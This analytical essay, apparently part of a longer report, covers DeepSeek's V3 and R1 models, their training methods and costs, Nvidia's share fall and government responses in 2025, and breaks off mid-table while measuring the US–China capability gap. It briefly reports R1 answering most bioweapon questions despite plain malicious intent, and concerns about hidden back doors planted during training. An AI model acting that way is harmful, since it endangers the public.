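OpenAI cut its prices twice within days. On 29 January it suggested that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models, and two days later it released a new reasoning model, o3-mini. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) described o3-mini as a response to R1, although OpenAI had announced the model in December.

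### How the models worked

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, parts of the network consist of many small subnetworks, the "experts". A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so the computing needed per token depends on the 37 billion active parameters.

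A router may overload some experts and leave others idle. Earlier designs penalised uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction, adding a number to each expert's score that it lowered when the expert had too much work and raised when the expert had too little.

DeepSeek's engineers also saved memory and time in other ways. They compressed the information the model stores about earlier tokens, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. This last step was especially useful on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China with slower connections to other chips. American export controls allowed Nvidia to sell it there until October 2023.

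For R1, DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The method appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that reached the right result in the required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

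Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the right answers have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason V3 mattered.

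DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer because it checked its work and tried other approaches more often.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on several thousand examples of readable reasoning before more reinforcement learning, and later on about 800,000 further examples. In a later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it wanted the readable style mainly for commercial reasons, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1 therefore tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek warned that this could lead users to trust R1 more than they should, and that the vivid style reflected DeepSeek's engineering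 more than any humanlike intelligence.

R1 displayed its reasoning, whereas o1 hid it. In his first review, *On DeepSeek's r1*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the visible reasoning the best part. Amodei suspected that it was a main reason for the attention R1 received, and pointed out that displaying it was a user interface choice. It did not affect R1's test scores. R1 also had faults that users would not notice in a first conversation. It could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and it was not much better than V3 at software engineering.

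### The six million dollars

The widely quoted training cost was for V3, although people usually attributed it to R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In September 2025, it published figures for R1's additional training, calculated the same way.

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
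| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1, including R1-Zero and training data | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| **V3 and R1** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The training hours reported for V3 are plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To complete them in the hours reported for main training, each chip would have had to average roughly 340 trillion operations a second, well within what an H800 can do. However, this check relies on DeepSeek's own token count, and Amodei noted that outsiders could verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek had used.

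The greater problem was the comparisons people made with the figure. DeepSeek had stated in the introduction to its V3 report that the sum excluded earlier research and trial runs. A figure calculated from chip hours also excludes salaries. The R1 figure omits preparatory experiments that were run on a smaller model with different chips.

Many people nevertheless compared the $6 million with the entire budgets of American companies. Mowshowitz likened this to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. If those reports are right, its hardware cost nearly 180 times the headline figure.

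By 28 January, Bank of America was calling the claim "misleading" because it omitted research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The criticism fit the claim as it circulated but was a little unfair to DeepSeek, which had disclosed the omission a month earlier.

Comparing single training runs is fairer, and V3 still looks cheap. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, or 14 to 34 times as much as V3. But those models were older, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling quickly.

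### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei tried to allow for that fall. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. He guessed that the cost of a given ability fell about fourfold each year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the best American models, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. In symbols:

expected saving = 4^(years since the older model) × 2

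Over a full year, the trend alone would make V3 eight times cheaper than Sonnet. V3's cost would therefore match the trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million, and would be higher than the trend predicted if Sonnet had cost less. Amodei, who knew Sonnet's cost but did not publish it, concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

Amodei's conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. He mentioned his team's older estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which covered only better algorithms. At that rate, costs would be expected to fall about 3.4-fold. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend would predict about $9 million for V3, and DeepSeek's cost would have been well below that. Amodei also ran a competing company and was arguing for stricter export controls. But he accepted DeepSeek's own figure, and customers could see that prices had been falling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original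 GPT-4, outscored it on almost every test at about a tenth of the price.

Amodei thought that R1 essentially replicated o1 and had probably cost very little to make from V3. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million produced huge gains, and that several companies could therefore build good reasoning models for a short time. The $294,000 cost that DeepSeek reported eight months later fits his account well.

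### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

Investors had a simple argument for selling Nvidia. If a company could train and run a leading model for a fraction of the expected cost, the world would need fewer chips than they had assumed. But the demand for chips has two parts:

chips needed = amount of AI use × computing per unit of use

Greater efficiency reduces the computing power needed for each use of AI. It also makes AI cheaper, so the amount of use may grow by more. *Coal, AI & Jevons*, from the Kent Clark Center, recounts that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument during the sell-off. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal consumption. R1 also increased the computing power needed per use in one respect, since a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before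 it answers.

Demand for chips grew. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later, Taboga reports. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient to use increases total consumption. The forecast of falling demand was wrong, but the figures don't show that cheap models caused the growth. American companies already planned to spend heavily, and OpenRouter's figures partly reflect its own success in attracting customers.

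Nvidia's shares also recovered most of the loss within about a month, but neither the rebound nor the later revenue shows whether investors overreacted in January 2025. The 17% drop would make sense if investors had come to see a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth only half of what they had thought.

The market fall was probably an overreaction, since little of the information available on 27 January supported such a large drop. V3's cost had been public for a month. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's chips, and anyone who wanted to run R1 needed chips too. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, questioned the danger to Nvidia that evening. Later that week, according to Blockworks, Meta and Microsoft repeated their plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. The fall was not absurd, though, because investors could reasonably have doubted that such plans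 would last. Shareholders might have asked why the companies needed so many chips.

Investors in companies that sell models had a different worry, that a good free model could take those companies' customers. On OpenRouter, the closed models of four leading American developers fell from 64% of use in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, even though total use of these models grew nearly fortyfold. Their share was still 62% a year after R1, so most of the loss was to later models.

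### Did DeepSeek cause the fall?

The journalist Tim Lee doubted the usual explanation. In Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*, he asked why a model trained on Nvidia's chips should be bad news for Nvidia, and why Wall Street had taken a week to react. According to Aussienomics, he suggested that the fall had more to do with President Trump than with China. Mowshowitz also suggested that people with inside knowledge of Trump's policy announcements may have been trading on it, but he offered no evidence.

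In the days before the fall, DeepSeek's app climbed the charts and outside analyses of R1 circulated. This gave investors who had ignored a technical paper new reasons to pay attention, which helps explain the delay. Chip makers' shares also fell sharply, while those of Amazon and Meta, which would benefit from cheaper AI, did not. That pattern fits a fear of falling demand for chips, but bad news about chip policy could have produced a similar one.

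Economists usually examine such questions with an event study, which compares a share's movement with what the wider market would lead them to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If Nvidia normally moved twice as far as the Nasdaq 100 (an invented figure), a 3% fall in the index would predict a 6% fall in Nvidia. Nvidia's 17% fall would then include an abnormal return of −11%. This shows that something affected Nvidia in particular, but not what it was.

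Taboga gives the raw returns without this adjustment and warns against reading them as effects of the release. Companies were announcing their results at the time, and good news may have offset some of DeepSeek's effect, so that effect could have been larger than even the full 17%. Taboga's comparison with July 2026 offers some support for the cost explanation. The broad American indices fell by almost exactly the same amounts around the release of Kimi K3 as they had around R1's, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%, and Kimi K3 came with no claim of cheap training. Two events are too few to prove much, and other news was affecting chip shares that July.

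Evidence about public attention doesn't settle the direction of cause and effect either. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream attention to 27 January, based on app rankings, press coverage and the market fall itself, not on the posts it studied. The date therefore can't show whether attention moved the market or the falling market attracted the attention.

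### Why this release caused a shock

Mowshowitz argued in June 2025 that R1 was impressive but not very surprising, and that several circumstances had combined to make it a sensation. His explanation mixes checkable facts with conjecture about what people thought.

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The "six million dollar" story | DeepSeek published the figure and its omissions | How many investors misunderstood it |
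| A free app with visible reasoning | The app topped Apple's chart, and o1 hid its reasoning | That the display made people overrate R1 |
| Release just before new American models | o3-mini appeared 11 days later | That R1 would have caused less alarm a month later |
| An early, cheap stage of reinforcement learning | R1's extra training cost $294,000 | That DeepSeek's shortage of chips would soon tell |
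| Quick release with little safety testing | DeepSeek listed faults it had not yet fixed | How much closer to its rivals this made it look |
| Belief that a company catching up would soon lead | DeepSeek had narrowed the gap | How many people reasoned this way |
| Demand for a story about China catching up, or open models winning | Advocates of both made the case publicly | How far they influenced investors |
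| Trading on inside knowledge of Trump's plans | None offered | The whole claim |

DeepSeek published the cost figure with V3 in December, and no comparable fall followed. The figure alone was therefore not enough to cause the January fall. R1's reasoning ability, the app, or the time that news takes to spread must have contributed.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, proposed another cause in a post that Mowshowitz quoted at the time. He suggested that many people had used only the weaker free versions of American chatbots. R1 was free, so it was the first reasoning model they had tried, and it surprised them. Mollick did not think R1 was generally better than o1 or Claude. If he was right about its users, some of them credited DeepSeek with progress that the whole industry had made over the previous year or more.

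Mowshowitz also named ten later candidates for a similar shock, nearly all of them Chinese releases, and none had the same effect. This fits his view that R1's effect depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. But he explained the shock afterward, and his list of circumstances is long enough to explain almost any outcome. He did propose one test in advance, writing in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that a disappointing successor to R1 would be strong evidence that the panic had been an overreaction, while one that held its position better than R1 would be a "huge deal".

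### What the alarm got right

R1 was a real advance, and researchers soon built on it. It probably became the first major language model to pass peer review when *Nature* published a version of the R1 paper in September 2025. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

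The same article weakens the suspicion that DeepSeek had simply copied OpenAI. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's training data, taken from the web, included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out copying completely, but results from other laboratories that had tried to reproduce the method suggested to him that it worked well enough without copying.

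The alarm also corrected some complacency about Chinese laboratories. Matt Sheehan, in Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), called DeepSeek's models "very impressive". Amodei thought the threat to American companies was greatly overstated, but he considered it geopolitically significant that, for the first time, a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. He judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Mowshowitz estimated at the time that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

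Many people had underreacted in December, when they paid little attention to DeepSeek's V3 model and its detailed technical report. By the end of January, an official who had assumed that Chinese laboratories were two years behind would have had good reason to reconsider, even if Nvidia's shares had never moved.

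## What governments did after DeepSeek, 2025

Within a week of the market fall, a US senator introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China, and Italy blocked DeepSeek's app. Politicians and lobbyists cited the company all year, but many had wanted the same policies before they heard of it. DeepSeek changed a policy only if officials would otherwise have acted differently or later. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the best evidence is what they had already planned and whether those plans changed after January.

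| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | OpenAI asks for federal rules that override state AI laws |
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | Trump tells officials to write an AI Action Plan |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses 17%; Senator Schumer speaks of a "Sputnik moment" |
| 29 January | Senator Hawley introduces his bill |
| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority blocks DeepSeek |
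| 11 February | Vice-President Vance speaks in Paris |
| 17 February | Xi Jinping meets DeepSeek's founder and other executives |
| 13 March | OpenAI cites DeepSeek in its advice on the Action Plan |
| 15 April | The US restricts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| 16 April | A House committee publishes its report on DeepSeek |
| 13 May | The US drops Biden's "diffusion rule", which limited chip sales worldwide |
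| 3 June | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 14 July | Nvidia announces that it will resume H20 sales |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 8 December | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 chip to China |
| 18 December | Trump signs a defence act that bars DeepSeek from Pentagon systems |

### What Trump had already decided

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). DeepSeek released R1 the same day, but Fortune (2024) reported that the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier and called the order "dangerous".

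Trump's replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), followed on 23 January and made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever conflicted with that aim, and write an AI Action Plan within 180 days.

R1 had been out for three days by then, so someone in the White House may have known about it, but the order mentions neither DeepSeek nor China. The market fall came four days later and cannot have caused either order. It also didn't speed up the Action Plan, which appeared on 23 July, a day after its 180-day deadline.

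### Speeches, a bill and bans

On the day of the fall, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment", which the investor Marc Andreessen had applied to R1, and said the news was precisely why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In a longer speech the next day, published by Senate Democrats as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he warned that if America fell behind in AI it would fall behind everywhere, and he asked for investment and legislation without naming a bill. He also told senators that DeepSeek's chatbot had topped Apple's chart within hours of its announcement, but R1 had already been out for a week.

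Trump's administration seemed caught off guard, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025). But Trump himself was fairly calm. *China's DeepSeek AI Coup* (Steidler) recounts that he called DeepSeek's achievement a "positive" as well as a wake-up call.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that went much further. It would have banned trade in AI technology with China, joint research with Chinese companies and American investment in Chinese AI. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), mentioned both DeepSeek and the fall in technology shares. Companies risked fines of up to $100 million, and TechSpot thought that someone who merely used DeepSeek's app might face 20 years in prison. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*,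 argued that the bill would damage the American lead it was meant to protect. For example, a ban on imports could have stopped American researchers from downloading R1 to study its methods or test its safeguards.

The bill had no cosponsors and no House companion when Hawley introduced it (Inside Global Tech, 2025). The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no later action (*Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, 2025). DeepSeek probably prompted the bill, or at least its timing, but the bill did not change American law.

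Bans on DeepSeek on government devices were more modest and more successful. Texas and Taiwan restricted its use in government within days of the fall, and Australia followed in early February. In December Congress added a ban to the annual defence act (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). It gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and barred contractors from using such AI in their Pentagon work. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, security testing and some missions. Another section of the act requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

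The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the Pentagon ban as covering systems from China generally, but for Chinese companies other than DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the act only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance. Congress singled out the developer that had made headlines, which is good evidence that R1's fame shaped the law.

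The DeepSeek app sends users' conversations to China, where the authorities can demand them, so banning it from official phones makes sense however good R1 is. But the act also bans running R1 on the Pentagon's own computers, even though a copy run there need not send anything to China. That broader ban needs a different justification, such as the fear that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model during training.

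Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, also acted over personal data. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what information it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app's sudden popularity explains the timing, but the Garante wasn't reacting to a Chinese lead in AI, since it had imposed a similar order on ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI restored that service about a month later after making changes.

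### The House committee's report

On 16 April, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the most detailed official case against DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Unmasked* accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models by distillation and using restricted chips. The committee based the distillation charge largely on what American companies had told it. Those companies had a commercial interest in the accusation, but only they could see the suspicious accounts.

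One of the report's figures changed as it spread. The committee cited a finding that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. Taipei Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses. The article listed several sensitive topics but did not make clear that the figure applied only to answers about such topics. Its readers would get a very wrong idea of how often DeepSeek censors answers to ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

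The report opens with an unnamed American AI executive saying that the US lead was closer to three months than 18. Amodei had put V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. Most of the committee's proposals did not depend on the three-month figure, including more money to enforce export controls, closer monitoring of Chinese AI and a ban on Chinese models in federal purchasing. The committee also asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. According to Gizmodo, the administration had restricted the H20 a day earlier, so the published report can't have caused that decision, although the committee had been pressing officials since January. The purchasing ban became law only for the Pentagon, in the form just described.

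### Did DeepSeek prove the chip controls wrong?

People on all sides of the argument about export controls took R1 as confirmation of their views. Two days after the market fall, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who couldn't buy unlimited chips had learned to manage with fewer, while their American competitors had less reason to economise. The article recommended investing at home to outpace China and warned that trying to hinder a rival could backfire.

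The history of DeepSeek's chips supports part of this argument. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how the first controls went wrong. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that exceeded only one limit. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on its A100 to slow the connections, and could then legally sell the chip in China as the A800. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, needed only a minor redesign. Officials knew about the problem by December 2022 but did not close the loophole until October 2023.

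The first controls therefore failed in an important way. R1 was much weaker evidence about the stricter rules of October 2023, because DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before then. A model like R1 was about as likely to appear whether or not those rules worked, so it should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of them.

The claim about scarcity is partly right. Many of DeepSeek's techniques are especially useful on chips with slow connections, which is the weakness that the controls created. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, and thought the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. Even if scarcity did make DeepSeek more efficient, the controls backfired only if the gain was worth more than the computing power it lost:

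effective computing power = computing power × efficiency

CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that computing power was growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. A developer that could not add computing power would need its algorithms to improve 13.8-fold a year to keep up with the combined growth. Chinese executives have also described a shortage of computing power as a handicap. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called it the most severe problem, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

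Amodei concluded that the controls were working and needed tightening. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and wanted to prevent China from getting that many. In his view, the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips from one company. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $100 billion. He also wanted to ban the H20, which is less useful for training models than for running them. Amodei had already called for stronger controls a few weeks before the market fall, so DeepSeek gave him a new argument for an existing position.

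The mix of DeepSeek's chips is his best evidence. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had the following:

| Chip | Number | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. By this estimate, only the H100s, a sixth of the total, must have reached China illegally. If smuggling had been easy, DeepSeek would presumably have bought more H100s, the best of these chips. But the estimate rests on anonymous sources, and Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls. The House committee drew on the same estimate when it reported that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export. That was accurate, but readers could easily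 miss that most of the chips had probably been legal to sell when DeepSeek got them.

Amodei's forecast is harder to test. He thought a temporary American lead might become lasting, because AI would help build better AI. If the lead doesn't last, export controls only delay rivals, and their value depends on how the United States uses the extra time.

Nvidia drew a third conclusion, that America should sell China more chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American technology. The argument is that if Chinese developers can make good models despite the controls, refusing to sell them chips costs American companies revenue and gives Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a protected market.

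This argument depends on Chinese buyers continuing to rely on Nvidia. Their government wants to reduce that reliance, and Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed its sale again. The argument also depends on the extra chips doing little for Chinese AI, but Wang's complaint about the shortage suggests otherwise. The Foundation for American Innovation added that open sales would raise chip prices for American companies and lower them for Chinese ones. That would be a cost to American companies for as long as Nvidia could not meet demand.

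American policy on chip exports tightened, then loosened. In April the administration required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which could cost the company $5.5 billion, according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. In May it dropped the AI diffusion rule, in July it agreed to let the H20 back into China, and in December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 there. In response, Schumer accused Trump of selling out America (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*).

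The April restriction on Nvidia's H20 is the most likely case of DeepSeek changing chip policy, because R1 had drawn attention to that chip. But the administration reversed the restriction within three months, after lobbying by Nvidia and during trade talks with China, so DeepSeek did not settle officials' view of the controls.

### Safety policy and lobbying

Vice-President J.D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Platformer, *America crafts an AI action plan*). He also cautioned against "excessive regulation" (Fox Business, *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*). DeepSeek's success two weeks earlier may have made his audience more receptive, but it doesn't explain his position, since Trump had revoked Biden's order before then. The first meeting in the series, in 2023,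 was called the AI Safety Summit, but even the organisers had moved away from the word "safety" before R1.

The release of R1 changed OpenAI's lobbying arguments much more than its requests. On 13 January, a week before the release, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) asked the federal government to replace the "growing patchwork" of state and international rules. Companies that voluntarily let the government test their models would in return be exempt from state rules on the same risks. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeated the request on 13 March in the company's advice on the Action Plan. He added that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and that state laws gave China an advantage. He also wrote that the proposals came from the January document or, in the case of copyright, updated it.

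Lehane reasoned that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is plausible, especially for a model that anyone can download, but it is also true of many other American laws, and it doesn't show that a particular safety rule slows an American company enough to matter. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year but didn't estimate what any of them would cost OpenAI.

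He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force it to make its models harmful. In reply, thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI #11* that DeepSeek can't alter a model that someone has already downloaded or take data from people who run their own copy. This answers much of the warning, though a developer could still hide something harmful in a model before publishing it.

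According to Platformer, OpenAI and Meta also cited DeepSeek to support policies they had sought before the company was well known. Meta wanted no export controls on open models, which it publishes itself. OpenAI wanted the right to train on copyrighted work and wrote that without it the AI race was "effectively over". Platformer's author, who disclosed that his partner worked at Anthropic, found that claim absurd.

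Anthropic cited DeepSeek to ask for more safety testing. It had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was plain. It wanted the government to be able to test new models quickly, whether foreign or domestic. A surprise release doesn't have to be an argument for lighter rules, though companies that wanted lighter rules presented DeepSeek's as one.

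Their main request, that federal law override state AI laws, failed in Congress in 2025. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but he could not repeal them himself. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

The Biden-era US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. His complaint resembled the 2024 Republican platform, and Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name in February. The US name change could therefore have happened without DeepSeek.

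CAISI's new duties are better evidence of influence. The institute was to make voluntary agreements with companies and check foreign AI systems for back doors and malign influence. In March, Lehane had suggested "reimagining" the institute along those lines and asked the government to evaluate foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". The similar wording doesn't prove that officials copied OpenAI, and the House committee had also asked for work on the risks of Chinese models. But before R1, few people in Washington thought Chinese chatbots needed such checks. CAISI kept the job of testing whether American models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the change of name did not end safety testing.

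The Action Plan of 23 July also had mixed origins. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, in line with what both Trump and OpenAI had wanted in January. It also encouraged American open-weight models. DeepSeek may have mattered more there, since the strongest free models were by then Chinese, but Meta had argued for open models for years. The plan supported research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and many organisations had given similar advice. Just Security found that the submissions broadly agreed on energy, state laws and export controls, so it is hard to credit the plan to any one company or Chinese model.

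### China's response

The Chinese government treated DeepSeek as a national success. On 17 February Xi Jinping met technology executives, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he had become less worried about China's lack of advanced chips, according to CSIS. Ren was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Huawei depends on state support, so Ren had a reason to sound optimistic.

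In China too, much of the policy was older than R1. The Cipher Brief says China has been trying to make its own chips for decades, but argues that the American controls greatly accelerated the effort. In August the State Council issued a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through the economy, but China's premier had announced an initiative of that name in March 2024. DeepSeek gave Chinese leaders a company to celebrate and more confidence in plans they already had.

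### The case that action was overdue

CSIS warned American policymakers that it would be "a great mistake" to dismiss DeepSeek as a product of theft and propaganda. Its analysis of the chip controls also suggests that some competition policy came too late, since officials took ten months to close a loophole they knew about. The House committee added that the budget of the office responsible for export controls had not kept pace with its work. Better enforcement would have been worthwhile even if R1 had failed. So would the committee's proposal to track Chinese developers, data centres and smuggling networks, which would make the government less likely to be surprised by a rival's progress.

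Governments can also take such measures without neglecting safety. Lawfare noted that the defence act that banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon also ordered guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, and set up a committee to study future AI capabilities.

Some overdue work was still undone long after the alarm faded. In January 2025, Brookings pointed out that Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting computing power abroad. In a later report, the House Select Committee on the CCP was still asking Congress to pass a bill that would let officials restrict such rentals.

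## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones, 2025 to 2026

The executive quoted by the House committee in April 2025 thought the American lead was closer to three months than 18, but outsiders could not check that opinion. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI have since published their methods along with estimates of the lead. Their estimates for 2026 range from about four to eight months, and much of the spread comes from the choice of tests and how scores are converted into months.

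An evaluator places old and new models on one scale of ability, then finds when an American model first reached the level of the current best Chinese model. If the best Chinese model in May matches the level American models first reached the previous September, China is eight months behind.

### One scale for all models

Models released years apart are hard to compare because they take different tests, and a test stops being useful once every new model passes it. CAISI and Epoch AI both borrow from item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. It uses the record of which test-takers answered which questions correctly to estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A student who correctly answers questions that most others miss gets a high ability score, and a question that only able students answer correctly gets a high difficulty score.

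CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are exp(θ − δ), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale, like the Elo ratings of chess players:

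ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) states that the odds on this scale increase tenfold for every 400 points. An earlier CAISI report gives a threefold increase for every 200 points, which is the same scale after rounding, since the square root of ten is about 3.2.

The formula gives each model a single number for ability. A model that is strong in science and weak in programming gets a number in between, which may describe it badly in both subjects. Epoch AI works with scores on whole benchmarks and fits a separate curve to each. A steep curve means a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. On Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

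### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five subjects, and weighted the subjects equally. The table compares V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was the strongest American model in the comparison, and with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
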